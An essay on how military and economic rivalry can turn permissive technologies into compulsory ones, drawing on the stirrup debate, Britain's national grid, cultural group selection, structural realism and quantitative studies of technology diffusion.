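# How Military and Economic Competition Can Make Optional Technologies Compulsory

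## Technologies that permit and technologies that compel

Historians, economists and political scientists have long argued over how much choice a new technology leaves to the people it reaches. Many inventions matter mainly because they make a particular way of running an army, a government or a business workable. Some people will dislike that way, but whether they can reject it may depend on what their neighbors do. A state that declines a new kind of army may still have to fight one, and a firm that declines a cheaper method still has to sell at its competitors' prices. The question has come up again with AI, which might let one authority do work that used to need many people's cooperation.

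The medieval historian Lynn White Jr. wrote in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that a new technology "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". The military historian Steven Walton (2022) quotes this line in *Stirrup Thesis*, a critique of White's argument. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has replied to White that military and economic competition can force a society to adopt a technology anyway. Both can be right, because the pressure Dafoe describes comes from rivals and not from the technology itself.

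A *permissive* technology makes an outcome possible without pushing anyone towards it. A *compulsory* technology puts any group that refuses it at such a competitive disadvantage that refusal is rare or does not last. A *reluctant adopter* is a state or firm that would decline a technology or arrangement if its rivals did too. Reluctant adopters are the cases to look for, because an eager adopter would have adopted the technology even without rivals.

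The war chariot is probably the clearest ancient example. Roland (2009), who sides with White, calls technology "a possibility, not an imperative" in *War and Technology*. But he also writes that after chariots appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, states from Egypt to Mesopotamia "either adopted chariots or ceased to compete in interstate war". At Kadesh in 1275 BCE, the Egyptians and Hittites sent an estimated 5,000 chariots against each other. Within a century the chariot had lost its dominance. Historians still dispute why, and proposed causes include iron weapons for infantry, new infantry tactics and the expense of the arms race. Roland takes this collapse as evidence against determinism. It is good evidence that no weapon dominates forever, but a king in 1500 BCE whose neighbors had chariots still had to adopt them or stop competing, even if he disliked them.

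### The argument in four premises

The claim that competition can make a permissive technology compulsory needs all of the following.

1. The technology makes possible an arrangement of armies, states or firms that was not workable before.
2. The arrangement gives those who adopt it an edge over rivals who do not.
3. Losing to rivals is costly enough to matter, as when it means conquest or bankruptcy.
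4. Those who decline therefore disappear, shrink or copy the adopters.

If these premises hold, the arrangement spreads even among groups that would rather not have it. That spread is *competitive selection*. But any of them can be false, and White's own example shows how.

White held that the Franks took up the stirrup in the eighth century and that it let a rider strike with the force of the horse behind the lance. Fighting this way called for specialists, so Frankish rulers endowed a class of mounted warriors with land, and a feudal aristocracy grew out of the grants. (White was not always faithful to his image of the door. Walton notes that elsewhere in the book he has things happening "inevitably".)

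The premise that the technology makes the arrangement possible is false if the arrangement already existed or could have existed without the technology. In *The Stirrup Controversy*, a survey of the military literature, Sloan (1994) points to heavily armored cavalry outside France that fought effectively without stirrups long before 700. Some of the changes in landholding and lordship that White attributed to the stirrup also seem to have begun before it arrived.

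A technology's apparent edge may be small, or may come from something else. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured how much force a rider could deliver with and without stirrups. Walton reports that stirrups added less than 30 percent, while the war saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century doubled the energy that reached the target. The experiment is not conclusive, because winning a battle takes more than a forceful lance strike. But the historical record also suggests that stirrups were less important than the thesis claims. The Anglo-Saxons had them and fought on foot. Arab sources describe the Franks fighting on foot at Tours in 732, the victory that the thesis was supposed to explain. Walton also cites Stephen Morillo's view that cavalry rose because rulers had little capacity to recruit and train good infantry. If he is right, mounted warriors had an edge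 over the bad infantry of their day, and a ruler who could drill foot soldiers would have felt much less pressure to adopt cavalry.

The premise that losing does serious harm is false wherever a group can lose and carry on much as before. A defeated state may only have to pay a modest tribute rather than be annexed, and a firm with loyal customers can trail its competitors for years.

As for the last premise, those who decline a technology may be able to respond without copying it. Roland contrasts two wars in Iraq. In the first Gulf War, Saddam Hussein met a mechanized American army with a mechanized Iraqi one, and lost. In the second, insurgents turned to sabotage, assassination and terror, which worked until the United States adjusted its own technology. Rivals might also agree that none of them will adopt a technology, in which case no one gains an edge.

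Even where all the premises hold, compulsion comes in degrees. Suppose that refusing some arrangement raises a state's risk of conquest from 1 percent a year to 2 percent. Refusal then lowers its chance of surviving ten years from about 90 percent to about 82 percent, and a people attached to its old institutions might well accept that. It lowers the chance of surviving a hundred years from about 37 percent to about 13 percent. So even if one generation is fairly free to refuse, few of the states that refuse will survive over a long enough time.

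The technology a country needs also depends on who its rivals are. Nearly every great power needed aircraft between the world wars, but the kind depended on its neighbors. Roland notes that Britain and the United States developed strategic bombers because water separated them from continental Europe, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters to contest the air over battlefields close to home.

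### Adopting a device and adopting its political use

A state may have no real choice about owning a device but still have a wide choice about who controls it. This matters most for *centralization*, the movement of control over revenue, force or decisions from many holders to one authority. To show that competition forced a country to centralize, one has to show that countries which used guns, railways or computers under dispersed control did worse, not just that the country had to have them.

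The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), examined Marx's claim that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He thought it was partly right. Hand-mill technology went with craftsmen who could work at home and largely at their own hours. The steam-mill needed less skilled workers who came to the factory and kept to the machinery's schedule, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had a similar technical base and called itself socialist, so Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written "industrial manager". Heilbroner said nobody could tell whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", only that it would bring the technician and the bureaucrat. On this account, technology determines much of how people organize work but little about who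 owns the factories or governs the country. The stirrup fits this pattern, since Sloan observes that armored cavalry with stirrups continued to fight outside France after 700 in societies without feudalism.

Heilbroner's essay belongs to a longer dispute over *technological determinism*, roughly the view that technology develops along its own path and shapes society as it does. He defended a mild form. He argued that production technology follows something like a fixed sequence because each stage draws on the knowledge and skill of the one before. Nobody could build an industry on steam engines, for example, until metalworkers could cast large cylinders accurately. Inventors also often reach the same invention at about the same time, which suggests a common path. Heilbroner borrowed William James's phrase "soft determinism" to describe technology's effect on society, and he tied the problem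 to a particular period. In a market economy, firms decide whether to adopt an improvement largely on market grounds, so new technology reaches people as an impersonal force, and in his time the means of public control over it were still rudimentary. This argument is close to the four premises, with the market supplying the pressure.

Writers on the other side, among them the *social constructivists*, hold that people's interests and institutions shape what a technology becomes. Heilbroner himself conceded some of this, noting that interchangeable parts were introduced first in France and then in England, failed to catch on in either, and succeeded in America, where government backed them and labor was expensive. The historian Thomas Hughes gives a fuller case in *Networks of Power* (1983), which the blog Understanding Society summarizes in *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical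 system* (2020). With much the same equipment to choose from, Chicago and Berlin built a few large power stations and London built a great many small ones, largely because of differences in political jurisdiction. But Hughes also found that London's fragmented supply held back its industry while Chicago's output grew fast. Dafoe reconciles the two camps by suggesting that each may be right at its own scale. A historian close to the events sees people choosing, while one who compares many competitors over a long period may see most of them reach the same outcome. Military historians have mostly stayed out of the argument, according to Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, though soldiers and political leaders often talk as if technology transforms war by itself.

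### British electricity supply

Britain's slow move from local power stations to a national grid illustrates most of these distinctions. Companies and local authorities began public supply around 1880, and the authorities guarded their part in it. According to Hughes in *Managing Change*, parishes and counties saw large systems as a threat because they would find it difficult or impossible to regulate a network that crossed their boundaries, and no single authority could easily take it into public ownership. Many had also invested in gas lighting or a small electric plant of their own. When the engineer Charles Merz tried to bring a coherent system to London in 1904 and 1905, these interests had enough votes in Parliament to stop him. Lloyd George told Merz that electricity supply was a matter of politics, not engineering.

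The result was a patchwork. In London, 70 local authorities supplied electricity from about 70 generating stations, at 10 different frequencies and 24 different voltages. Across the country, 327 local authorities and 230 private companies supplied electricity in 1916. Engineers knew this was inefficient. If stations were linked, the most efficient plants could carry the steady load and the others could run only at peaks. Serving a large area also made better use of the same equipment, because factories, trams and household lamps draw power at different hours. Merz had already helped to build such a system on the industrial northeast coast, around Newcastle.

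The First World War gave him a new argument. In a 1917 report for the Ministry of Reconstruction he appealed to national survival and to the struggle for industrial supremacy that would follow the peace. He argued that the leading industrial powers used the most advanced energy technology, which was regional supply, and that Britain would fall behind without it. Parliament responded with a weak law, the Electricity (Supply) Act of 1919, which set up commissioners who could create joint authorities only where local undertakings volunteered. Few did. Western Power Distribution's *World War One and the electricity network* counts just two joint authorities in the four regions the company later served. A new committee under Lord Weir then compared electricity use per head and found Britain behind Switzerland, Tasmania and Shanghai. Its technical advisers forecast that a grid would cut the cost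 of generation by 42 percent between 1925 and 1932. In 1926 Parliament passed the Act that created the national grid.

It is unclear how far rivalry compelled Britain to link its power systems. Linked systems were clearly possible and had advantages, but what Britain stood to lose without them is harder to judge, since it had won the war with its patchwork in place. A grid that makes electricity much cheaper is also worth having even if no rival has one, so Britain as a whole may not have been a reluctant adopter. Merz had wanted large systems for more than a decade before the war let him present them as a matter of survival, which is a reason for some caution about his appeal. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, gives military rivalry a larger part than Hughes does, arguing that from the First World War onwards the state was driven less by efficiency than by the wish to keep industry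 running through air attack, strikes, sabotage and accidents, since a network can route power around a damaged station. If so, the pressure of rivals was stronger than the talk of cheap power suggests, though strikes and accidents would have been a worry even without enemies.

The local authorities are better candidates for reluctant adopters, although an Act of Parliament, rather than a competitor, finally overrode them. The pressure to link supplies also left open who should own the grid. Britain placed its grid under a body outside the existing ministries. In Bavaria, where the engineer Oskar von Miller fought a similar battle against the ministries in Munich, the plan was for the state to own half of the transmission company and the existing utilities the rest.

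Defeat by better-electrified rivals did not cause the change in either country. No foreign utility had taken a British town's customers. Merz and the Weir committee could point only to possible future losses, and Britain did not pass a law with real powers until nine years after the 1917 report.

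## How defeat, imitation and anticipation spread a technology

Merz and the Weir committee helped to change British policy by warning of a possible defeat. Dafoe's theory of competition covers cases like theirs as well as outright conquest. He set it out in *On Technological Determinism*, a 2015 article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, and called it *military-economic adaptationism*. Dafoe thought technological determinism deserved to be taken more seriously, though scholars mostly use the term to label claims they want to dismiss. As a mechanism for it, he proposed that military and economic competition can confine societies and their technologies to a narrow set of paths.

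The theory applies when competition is intense and prolonged, technology enables new arrangements of people and machines, and some of those arrangements give their users a military or economic advantage. The advantageous arrangements should then spread, and groups should find it hard to keep arrangements that weaken them, however much members value those arrangements. The general direction of change should be fairly predictable over the long run, even if nobody intends it and many decisions could have gone differently.

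Because of these conditions, the theory explains little about isolated islands or about design choices that don't affect a group's strength. Dafoe presents it as a special case of a more general theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*, which can also include the explanations that social constructivists prefer.

### Defeat, imitation and anticipation

An arrangement spreads most directly when groups with weaker arrangements lose wars or go bankrupt, and stronger groups take over their land or customers. The mix of arrangements then changes even though no group chooses to switch. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, give an example from the anthropologist Raymond Kelly's work on the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment from a groom's family to the bride's, led to larger tribes than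 the Dinka had, and larger tribes could send more men to a fight. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The losers need not be killed for an arrangement to spread this way, and many Dinka lineages survived, often by joining Nuer tribes.

Showing that a practice spread through the removal of groups requires a record of the groups that vanished and evidence that they already differed from the winners in the relevant way. It also helps to know whether outsiders could have seen the practice. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates why. If one gang of lobster fishers uses radios, its neighbors can see the antennas on the boats and copy them. They cannot see a good bookkeeping system, but it could still spread if gangs that never develop one tend to fail. Removal can go no faster than groups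 fail, so it usually takes generations, although a single conqueror can occasionally take over a region in a few decades.

Imitation spreads an arrangement without displacing any group. When a rival succeeds, other groups copy whatever they think caused the success. Kenneth Waltz and other theorists of international politics relied heavily on this process. Copying a weapon can take a few years, but copying the system that funds it may take decades. Institutions are harder to copy because outsiders seldom see all the rules that make another country's tax office or officer corps work, and a country cannot easily test those rules on a few people first.

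The timing of adoption is the best evidence of imitation. If a group imitated a rival, it should have adopted the technology after learning of the rival's success, and adopted the visible parts before the hidden ones. Copying alone is weak evidence that the thing copied gives an advantage, because generals might copy the uniforms of an army that won because of its railways. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares cultural transmission to contagion, since a practice can spread from group to group whether or not it benefits them.

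In *anticipatory adaptation*, which Dafoe calls vicarious selection, leaders imagine a contest with a rival, judge which arrangement would lose, and drop it before the rival can exploit it. This is potentially the fastest channel, since it can work as quickly as a government can pass a law. Japan's reformers in the late nineteenth century, for instance, acted before any foreign power had conquered the country.

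Fear of conquest can limit a state's choices even when no army has lost and no state has disappeared. This is easy to miss, because a historian who reads the minutes finds people weighing options and reformers winning the argument, perhaps with talk of efficiency or progress that they sincerely believe. If most of those people thought the other option led to conquest, they had less freedom than the historian might conclude. The test is whether they would have made the same decision without rivals. Private regret about a reform that an official publicly supports would be good evidence that they would not have. Other evidence would be that the most exposed states reformed first, or that reforms lapsed once a threat receded. Public warnings of danger are much weaker evidence, because people like Merz use them to sell plans they already favor. Leaders can also be wrong about what will win, in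 which case anticipation spreads an arrangement with no real advantage.

### How long spread takes

A small advantage can remake a whole population of states, but it may need a very long time. Suppose a share *p* of groups has some arrangement. The odds of finding it in a group picked at random are *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1 to 99 when 1 percent have it and 99 to 1 when 99 percent do. Going from one to the other multiplies the odds by 99 × 99, or 9,801. If the odds grow by a factor of (1 + *s*) each year, the number of years this takes is

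ln(9,801) / ln(1 + *s*).

| Yearly growth in odds (*s*) | From 1% to 99% | From 10% to 90% | Share of refusers that must fail each year if removal does all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 920 years | about 440 years | 1% |
| 0.10 | 96 years | 46 years | 9% |
| 0.50 | 23 years | 11 years | 33% |

The last column assumes that adopters never fail and that they replace the groups that do. Conquest would have to be extraordinarily frequent for a third of all refusers to fail every year. So when an arrangement spreads through a population of states within a generation, imitation or anticipation probably accounts for most of the spread.

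The earlier example, in which refusal raises a state's risk of conquest from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, is near the top of the table. If other states replaced the conquered ones in proportion to their numbers, the arrangement would take about 900 years to spread from 1 percent to 99 percent. Spread also looks slow at the start. At *s* = 0.10, an arrangement takes 25 years to get from 1 percent to 10 percent, and an observer at that point could easily conclude that nearly everyone had refused it successfully.

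The formula is only a guide because it assumes a constant advantage. Groups that refuse the new arrangement may find a counter to it, or the advantage may shrink once adopters mostly face each other. The formula also requires a large number of groups, since among ten great powers one incompetent general could matter more than a 1 percent advantage.

### Clan warfare in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) made the best-known attempt to measure how quickly groups die out, in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*. They used ethnographers' accounts of warfare in New Guinea to calculate the share of groups that died out in each 25-year generation. Typically, a clan lost a war to a neighbor and its members scattered to relatives in other clans. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, gives rates of 1.6 to 31.3 percent of clans per generation, with a median of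 16.7 percent. The rate was 18 percent among the Mae Enga, where by one estimate 35 percent of men died of war-related causes.

Soltis and colleagues concluded that extinction at the rates they found could spread a helpful trait through most of a population of groups in 500 to 1,000 years. The formula above gives a similar answer in the best case, where every clan that dies out lacks the trait and the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. At the median extinction rate, the trait would then go from 10 percent to 90 percent in about 600 years. If instead 12 percent of clans with the trait and 20 percent of clans without it died out each generation, going from 1 percent to 99 percent would take about 2,400 years.

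A more basic gap in the evidence is that the New Guinea cases contained little information about which traits the wars might have favored, as Richerson and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, acknowledge. The study measured how often clans died out. This sets an upper limit on how fast selection could have gone but doesn't show that selection took place. If the clans that died out were just unlucky, their defeat didn't favor any arrangement.

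Farming in New Guinea is almost as old as in the Fertile Crescent and warfare there was fierce, so a theory in which war builds states would seem to predict states there long ago. Turchin explains their absence by arguing that clans often died out but the larger groups they belonged to rarely did. The island has more than 1,000 languages, which means that few peoples ever displaced their neighbors over a wide area. Mountains and dense forest kept fighting local, between clans that shared a language. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers and then Russians spread in turn across thousands of kilometers. If Turchin is right, the intensity of war is a poor guide to the pressure on a society's institutions unless the groups at war have different institutions.

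### Warfare and the growth of large states

In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie, Turner and colleagues tested the same idea over a much larger area. They simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE on a grid that reproduced the real landscape. Communities in the simulation could acquire institutions that were a burden to maintain but helped large groups stay together, which gave them an advantage in war. Chariots, cavalry and other military technologies made war more intense as they spread, while rugged land made it less intense. The simulation accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states actually appeared. When the researchers removed the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16 percent.

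That difference is impressive but less decisive than it looks, because horses and chariots spread along routes that could also have carried trade, crops and ideas. A later study has the same weakness. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe...* (Currie, Turchin, Turner and colleagues, 2020) covered 3,000 years of history and found that large societies were more common where farming was older and where the steppe was closer. It found no support for the popular idea that naturally productive land made the difference. But it used distance from the steppe as a stand-in for the intensity of war, so the effects of anything else that varied with that distance would have been attributed to war.

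*Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), by Turchin, Whitehouse, Gavrilets and colleagues, compared rival explanations more directly, using Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies century by century. The researchers tested 17 possible drivers, including proxies for class conflict and the provision of public goods, in more than 100,000 combinations. The combination of rising agricultural productivity and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry, best predicted growth in societies' scale and complexity.

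This is better evidence than the simulation because the analysis could have favored other explanations. It still rests on surviving records, and large states leave more records of their weapons than small ones. Other studies in this field don't provide much of an independent check. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematical models to history, found eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which drew on Seshat.

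None of this work separates the effects of defeat, imitation and anticipation well. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, conclude that interaction between societies was the most important source of large-scale change, but they count warfare, cultural exchange and selective imitation all as interaction. They also find long periods of apparent stability broken by rapid change. An occasional military invention might produce that pattern, but a constant yearly advantage would not.

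Competition does not have to make groups alike, even in a model where war is relentless. *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution* simulated small groups that could merge into larger ones. The first merged groups appeared after about 100 simulated years and then spread rapidly, mainly by outnumbering their opponents. Their sizes later diverged, and for hundreds of years most were either small or very large.

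### Why rivals select harder than nature

The amount of grain a village needs to survive the winter doesn't depend on how well its neighbors farm or store theirs. Once its methods are good enough, the village can keep whatever other customs it likes. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, similarly argue that practices closely dependent on the local environment become less likely to change once they make the best use of the available resources. A village that has to defeat its neighbors has no fixed standard to meet, because the strength it needs depends on theirs. Each improvement on one side makes the other side's old methods less adequate.

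Dafoe expects this pressure to determine outcomes most strongly in war between culturally distant groups and least strongly in regulated markets. Distant enemies share few rules about how to fight or how to treat the defeated, so the loser may lose its independence or its whole way of life. They are also likely to differ more in how they organize themselves, so the outcome of a war has more effect on which institutions survive. By contrast, when one Mae Enga clan destroyed another, much the same institutions continued under the winner.

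Regulation weakens the competitive pressure on firms. The law forbids some ways of winning, such as sabotage or selling dangerous goods, so firms that would rather not use them lose nothing by abstaining. Business failure is also less final than military defeat, because a bankrupt firm's employees can take other jobs and its owners can start again. Markets still remove firms, and productivity studies can measure how severely, but a government can change the rules of competition, whereas nobody can do this when two hostile peoples go to war. Wars between states that share a religion or a diplomatic tradition presumably fall somewhere in between.

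### Just-so stories and divergent technologies

Explanations of this kind are easy to invent after the fact. Someone can reason that a state survived, so it must have been competitive, so its institutions must have given it an advantage. Critics of evolutionary explanations call these just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals came to look as they do. Even *Human Cultures Are Primarily Adaptive at the Group Level*, which defends the view in its title, holds that researchers have to test case by case whether a trait is adaptive. The trait might instead have spread by chance or as a by-product of something else, or it might suit conditions that no longer exist.

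An explanation avoids circular reasoning if it identifies the winner's advantage without inferring it from the victory. Kelly's account of the Nuer does this fairly well, because one can check the marriage customs, the size of the tribes and the number of fighters without knowing who won. If the theory relied more heavily on the record of survivors, it would be impossible to refute.

Even when an arrangement strengthened a group, people may have adopted it for their own benefit. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete, but argues that people judge their group's norms by self-interest and reshape them where they can. Because a person's fortunes often depend on the group's, especially in a conflict, self-interest will often produce rules that help the group too. A king might build a standing army to protect himself from his own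 nobles, and the army might also happen to be useful against foreigners. Reforms that strengthened a state at the expense of the people who carried them out are therefore much better evidence for Dafoe's argument than reforms that also benefited those people.

*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports many cases of societies that shrank because they failed to develop institutions for controlling a larger area or coping with new conditions. Increases in complexity were still more common than decreases, as one would expect if a steady pressure favored larger and more complex societies. This pattern fits Dafoe's theory, but it doesn't show that the pressure was competition.

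The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, writing as criticalmaas in *No True Scotland*, raises a different objection, that societies have followed a wider range of technological paths than determinists suppose. Cahokia, near modern St. Louis, became a dominant and hierarchical society without a writing system. Marshall Islanders made navigational charts out of sticks as memory aids. Neolithic subsistence farmers in Britain built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in volume to the pyramids of Giza. Maas argues that excluding such cases because they are premodern is arbitrary. People who exclude them tend to define a real technological civilization as one that took the expected path, so their conclusion that all real civilizations took that path is circular.

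Most of these examples are weak evidence against military-economic adaptationism, which predicts convergence only where competition is intense and some arrangement is clearly better. Silbury Hill gave no one much military advantage, and Cahokia had no literate rivals. But defenders who make this argument need a way to measure the intensity of competition that doesn't depend on whether societies converged. Otherwise, every case of divergence counts by definition as a case of weak competition.

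Maas's stronger evidence comes from cases where well-equipped states lost. The Sea Peoples, raiders of the late Bronze Age, helped bring down states whose technologies they lacked, and societies without central bureaucracies often prospered next to empires or outlasted them. Elaborate supply chains sometimes left states more exposed to ecological shocks. Maas grants that competition can play a large role in the history of technology, but warns of survivorship bias, since the societies we know best are disproportionately the ones that lasted or built in stone. For example, in the second century CE the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall at Peshawar, which eventually burned down after lightning strikes.

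The Khitan are probably the most awkward of his examples. They ruled part of northern China and the steppe beyond it, with one administration for the nomads and another for the settled population. They faced competition from the rich and populous Song empire, which they bordered for more than a century and a half and which made them annual payments for much of that time. Competition on that frontier would have hurt a weak government, but it evidently allowed more than one kind of strong government.

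## Selection and socialization in structural realism

The Khitan and the Song were rivals for more than a century and a half but still governed differently. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected rivals to grow more alike than these two did. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded *structural realism*, the theory that the absence of a world government and the distribution of power shape how states behave.

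### From anarchy to imitation

Waltz started from two assumptions. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) sets them out and then criticizes them. The first is that states are the main actors in international politics and have no authority above them, a condition political scientists call *anarchy*. The second is that states want above all to survive. A state under attack has no police to call, so it must rely on its own strength and on allies who may not come, which is known as *self-help*. Every state therefore has a reason to watch its rivals' strength, because they may later use what they gain today against it.

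Waltz compared states to firms. A market arises from many firms each trying to make money. Nobody designs it, but once it exists it limits what any of them can do. A firm that spends more than it earns eventually goes bankrupt, however good its owner's reasons. A state that neglects its security likewise risks decline or destruction.

Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this comparison to economists of the early 1950s, including Armen Alchian and Stephen Enke. Critics had shown that managers rarely made the calculations that economic theory attributed to them. Alchian and Enke replied that the theory didn't need managers to make them, because firms that happened to act profitably would survive and come to dominate. Enke compared successful entrepreneurs to houseflies that happen to be in a warm house on a cold night and are no cleverer than the flies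 dying outside.

In Waltz's theory, the structure of international politics shapes states through competition and socialization. Competition rewards states whose methods work, while other states decline or disappear. Socialization leads states to conform to accepted practice, which includes imitating successful rivals. Waltz therefore expected the weapons and even the strategies of the leading powers to look much the same.

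Waltz does not count changes in technology as changes in structure. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he calls the introduction of nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest such change in history, but points out that states still had to provide for their own security afterwards. On this view, a new weapon changes what states can do, and anarchy makes the weapon dangerous to ignore.

### Whether states must be rational

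Waltz wrote that his "theory requires no assumptions of rationality." He thought foreign policy was too complicated for leaders to calculate well, and he saw great powers repeatedly ruin themselves by trying to dominate their regions. His theory could allow for these errors because it relied on selection. As long as states suffer for their leaders' blunders, international politics can still produce prudent states, much as a market can produce efficient firms even when managers are guessing.

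The theory cannot predict what any particular state will do. Waltz accepted this limitation and claimed only to explain broad outcomes, such as the coalitions that tend to form against an overly ambitious power. Mearsheimer replies that these outcomes consist largely of what the great powers do. If they often act foolishly, there is little reason to expect a coalition to form in time, and none formed against Germany in the 1930s. Mearsheimer also thinks Waltz's world would be more violent than Waltz supposed. A sensible state surrounded by potentially reckless ones cannot count on deterring them or on its allies' judgment, so it has good reason to seek as much power as it can get, and sometimes to attack first.

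Mearsheimer's theory assumes that great powers usually act rationally. Rendall objects that the theory does not explain why they would, since rulers have interests of their own and have often acted out of honor or ideology.

For a reluctant adopter, much of this dispute is about when the pressure to adopt a new arrangement begins. It begins as soon as rivals can foresee the advantage if they calculate well, but if they blunder, it may not begin until someone loses a war. A state that refuses may therefore be safe for decades because its neighbors haven't noticed their opportunity. But it can't plan on that, and a reckless neighbor may attack when a sensible one would not. Barry Posen takes a position between the two. As Mearsheimer summarizes it, states follow realist logic when they face a serious threat, but in safer times their armed forces fall back on habits that suit the organization.

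### Copying the most successful army

Posen examined imitation directly in *Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power* (1993), which follows France and Prussia, later Germany, from the French Revolution to the First World War. Revolutionary France conscripted its citizens, which gave it very large armies and let it replace losses quickly. Posen argues that such armies needed soldiers who would go on fighting when scattered and out of their officers' sight, and that governments spread nationalism and schooling partly to produce them. Prussia turned to universal conscription after Napoleon crushed it in 1806. After Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1870–71, France moved towards universal service and expanded its schools.

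The order of events fits imitation well, because each country copied the other after losing to it. Prussia was also plausibly a reluctant adopter, since many of its conservatives feared what armed subjects might do to the monarchy. The schools are weaker evidence, because French republicans also wanted them to reduce the Church's influence. After 1815 France went back to a smaller army of long-serving soldiers, remained a great power for half a century, and did not need a Prussian-style army until it had to fight Prussia.

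Rendall points out that the inventor of an arrangement may not gain from its spread. French nationalism helped Napoleon conquer half of Europe, but Germany copied it, and a united Germany then eclipsed France.

João Resende-Santos studied how South American states copied foreign armies in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007). Chile began hiring German officers in 1885, soon after defeating Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific. Argentina, which came close to war with Chile over their border in the Andes, hired German instructors around 1900. Brazil was in less danger and moved more slowly. It sent some officers to train in Germany before the First World War, but after Germany lost, it brought in a French military mission. Resende-Santos concludes that states copied whichever army had most recently proved itself in war, and that the most threatened states copied soonest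 and most thoroughly.

Brazil's switch from Germany to France is good evidence that governments were trying to copy a winner. The connection between threat and speed also fits the idea that fear drove the reforms, though three countries are too few to establish it. These cases can't show whether German methods gave anyone an advantage in South America. Chile had won its war before the Germans came, and it settled its dispute with Argentina peacefully in 1902, so the two reformed armies never fought each other.

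Many states never copy the leading military power. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains this by how much an innovation costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are demanding in both respects. A navy needs ships, aircraft and trained crews, and officers who built their careers on battleships have to give up some of their standing. Very few navies have operated large carriers, and the others have relied on submarines, land-based aircraft or an ally's fleet. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganization. Suicide bombing costs little but requires more reorganization, and Horowitz found that older armed groups with settled methods were slower to adopt it than newer ones.

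Horowitz's cases are evidence against the expectation that rivals will end up with similar forces. They are much weaker evidence that states are free to refuse an innovation, because a state that cannot afford carriers has not chosen to go without them. To learn whether refusal is safe, researchers would need to study countries that could have adopted an innovation but chose not to.

### Power and the speed of adoption

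We can't tell from case studies how strong the pressure from rivals usually is. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tried to measure it across two centuries of history.

In Milner and Solstad's model, a government chooses how far to support a new technology, from 0 (blocking it) to 1. Established firms lobby against the technology and consumers lobby for it. With probability *p*, the country gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength is equally likely to fall anywhere between −γ and γ. If one side is much weaker, it backs down. If the two are close in strength, both escalate, and the stronger is more likely to win. Milner and Solstad define the system's competitiveness as *p*/γ, so it rises when disputes become more likely or states are closer in strength. When competitiveness rises, extra strength is more likely to decide a dispute, so the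 government supports the technology more. The firms also resist less, because they too would suffer if the country lost.

To test this, Milner and Solstad tracked the use per head of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They compared the yearly growth in use with an index of how concentrated power was among states:

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

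Here *n* is the number of states and πᵢ is state *i*'s share of the world's resources, averaged over population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has all the resources.

Adoption was faster when power was more evenly spread. A fall of one standard deviation in the concentration index, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with use growing 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent, or about 31 percent faster. The study found smaller effects for regime type, civil war and interstate war. Past changes in concentration helped predict adoption, but past adoption did not help predict concentration. The relationship also held in a sample of only minor powers, and it was about 20 percent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are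 of little use in a conflict.

The main analysis has more than 80,000 observations, but every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the key variable takes fewer than 200 values. The score also usually changes little from one year to the next, which makes the observations less informative than they sound. The study's error estimates allow for correlation within each country's use of each technology, but not among all countries in the same year. Milner and Solstad also ran the test on 188 worldwide yearly averages, and the concentration score alone accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the pace of adoption. But controlling for the world's average level of democracy reduced the estimated effect by about a third, and controlling for other worldwide trends, such as those in trade, might reduce it further.

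Milner and Solstad support their statistics with the history of Sweden's railways. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, but it reversed its position soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications in a speech to the assembly. By the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on railways.

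The war seems to have changed minds in Stockholm, but it illustrates the statistical result poorly. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which would speed up adoption by about a tenth by the study's estimate. Alarm at the war itself explains the vote better. Railways also cut freight rates by more than half, so Sweden had reason to want them even without enemies. The reluctance came from large landowners, who feared the political effects of industrialization.

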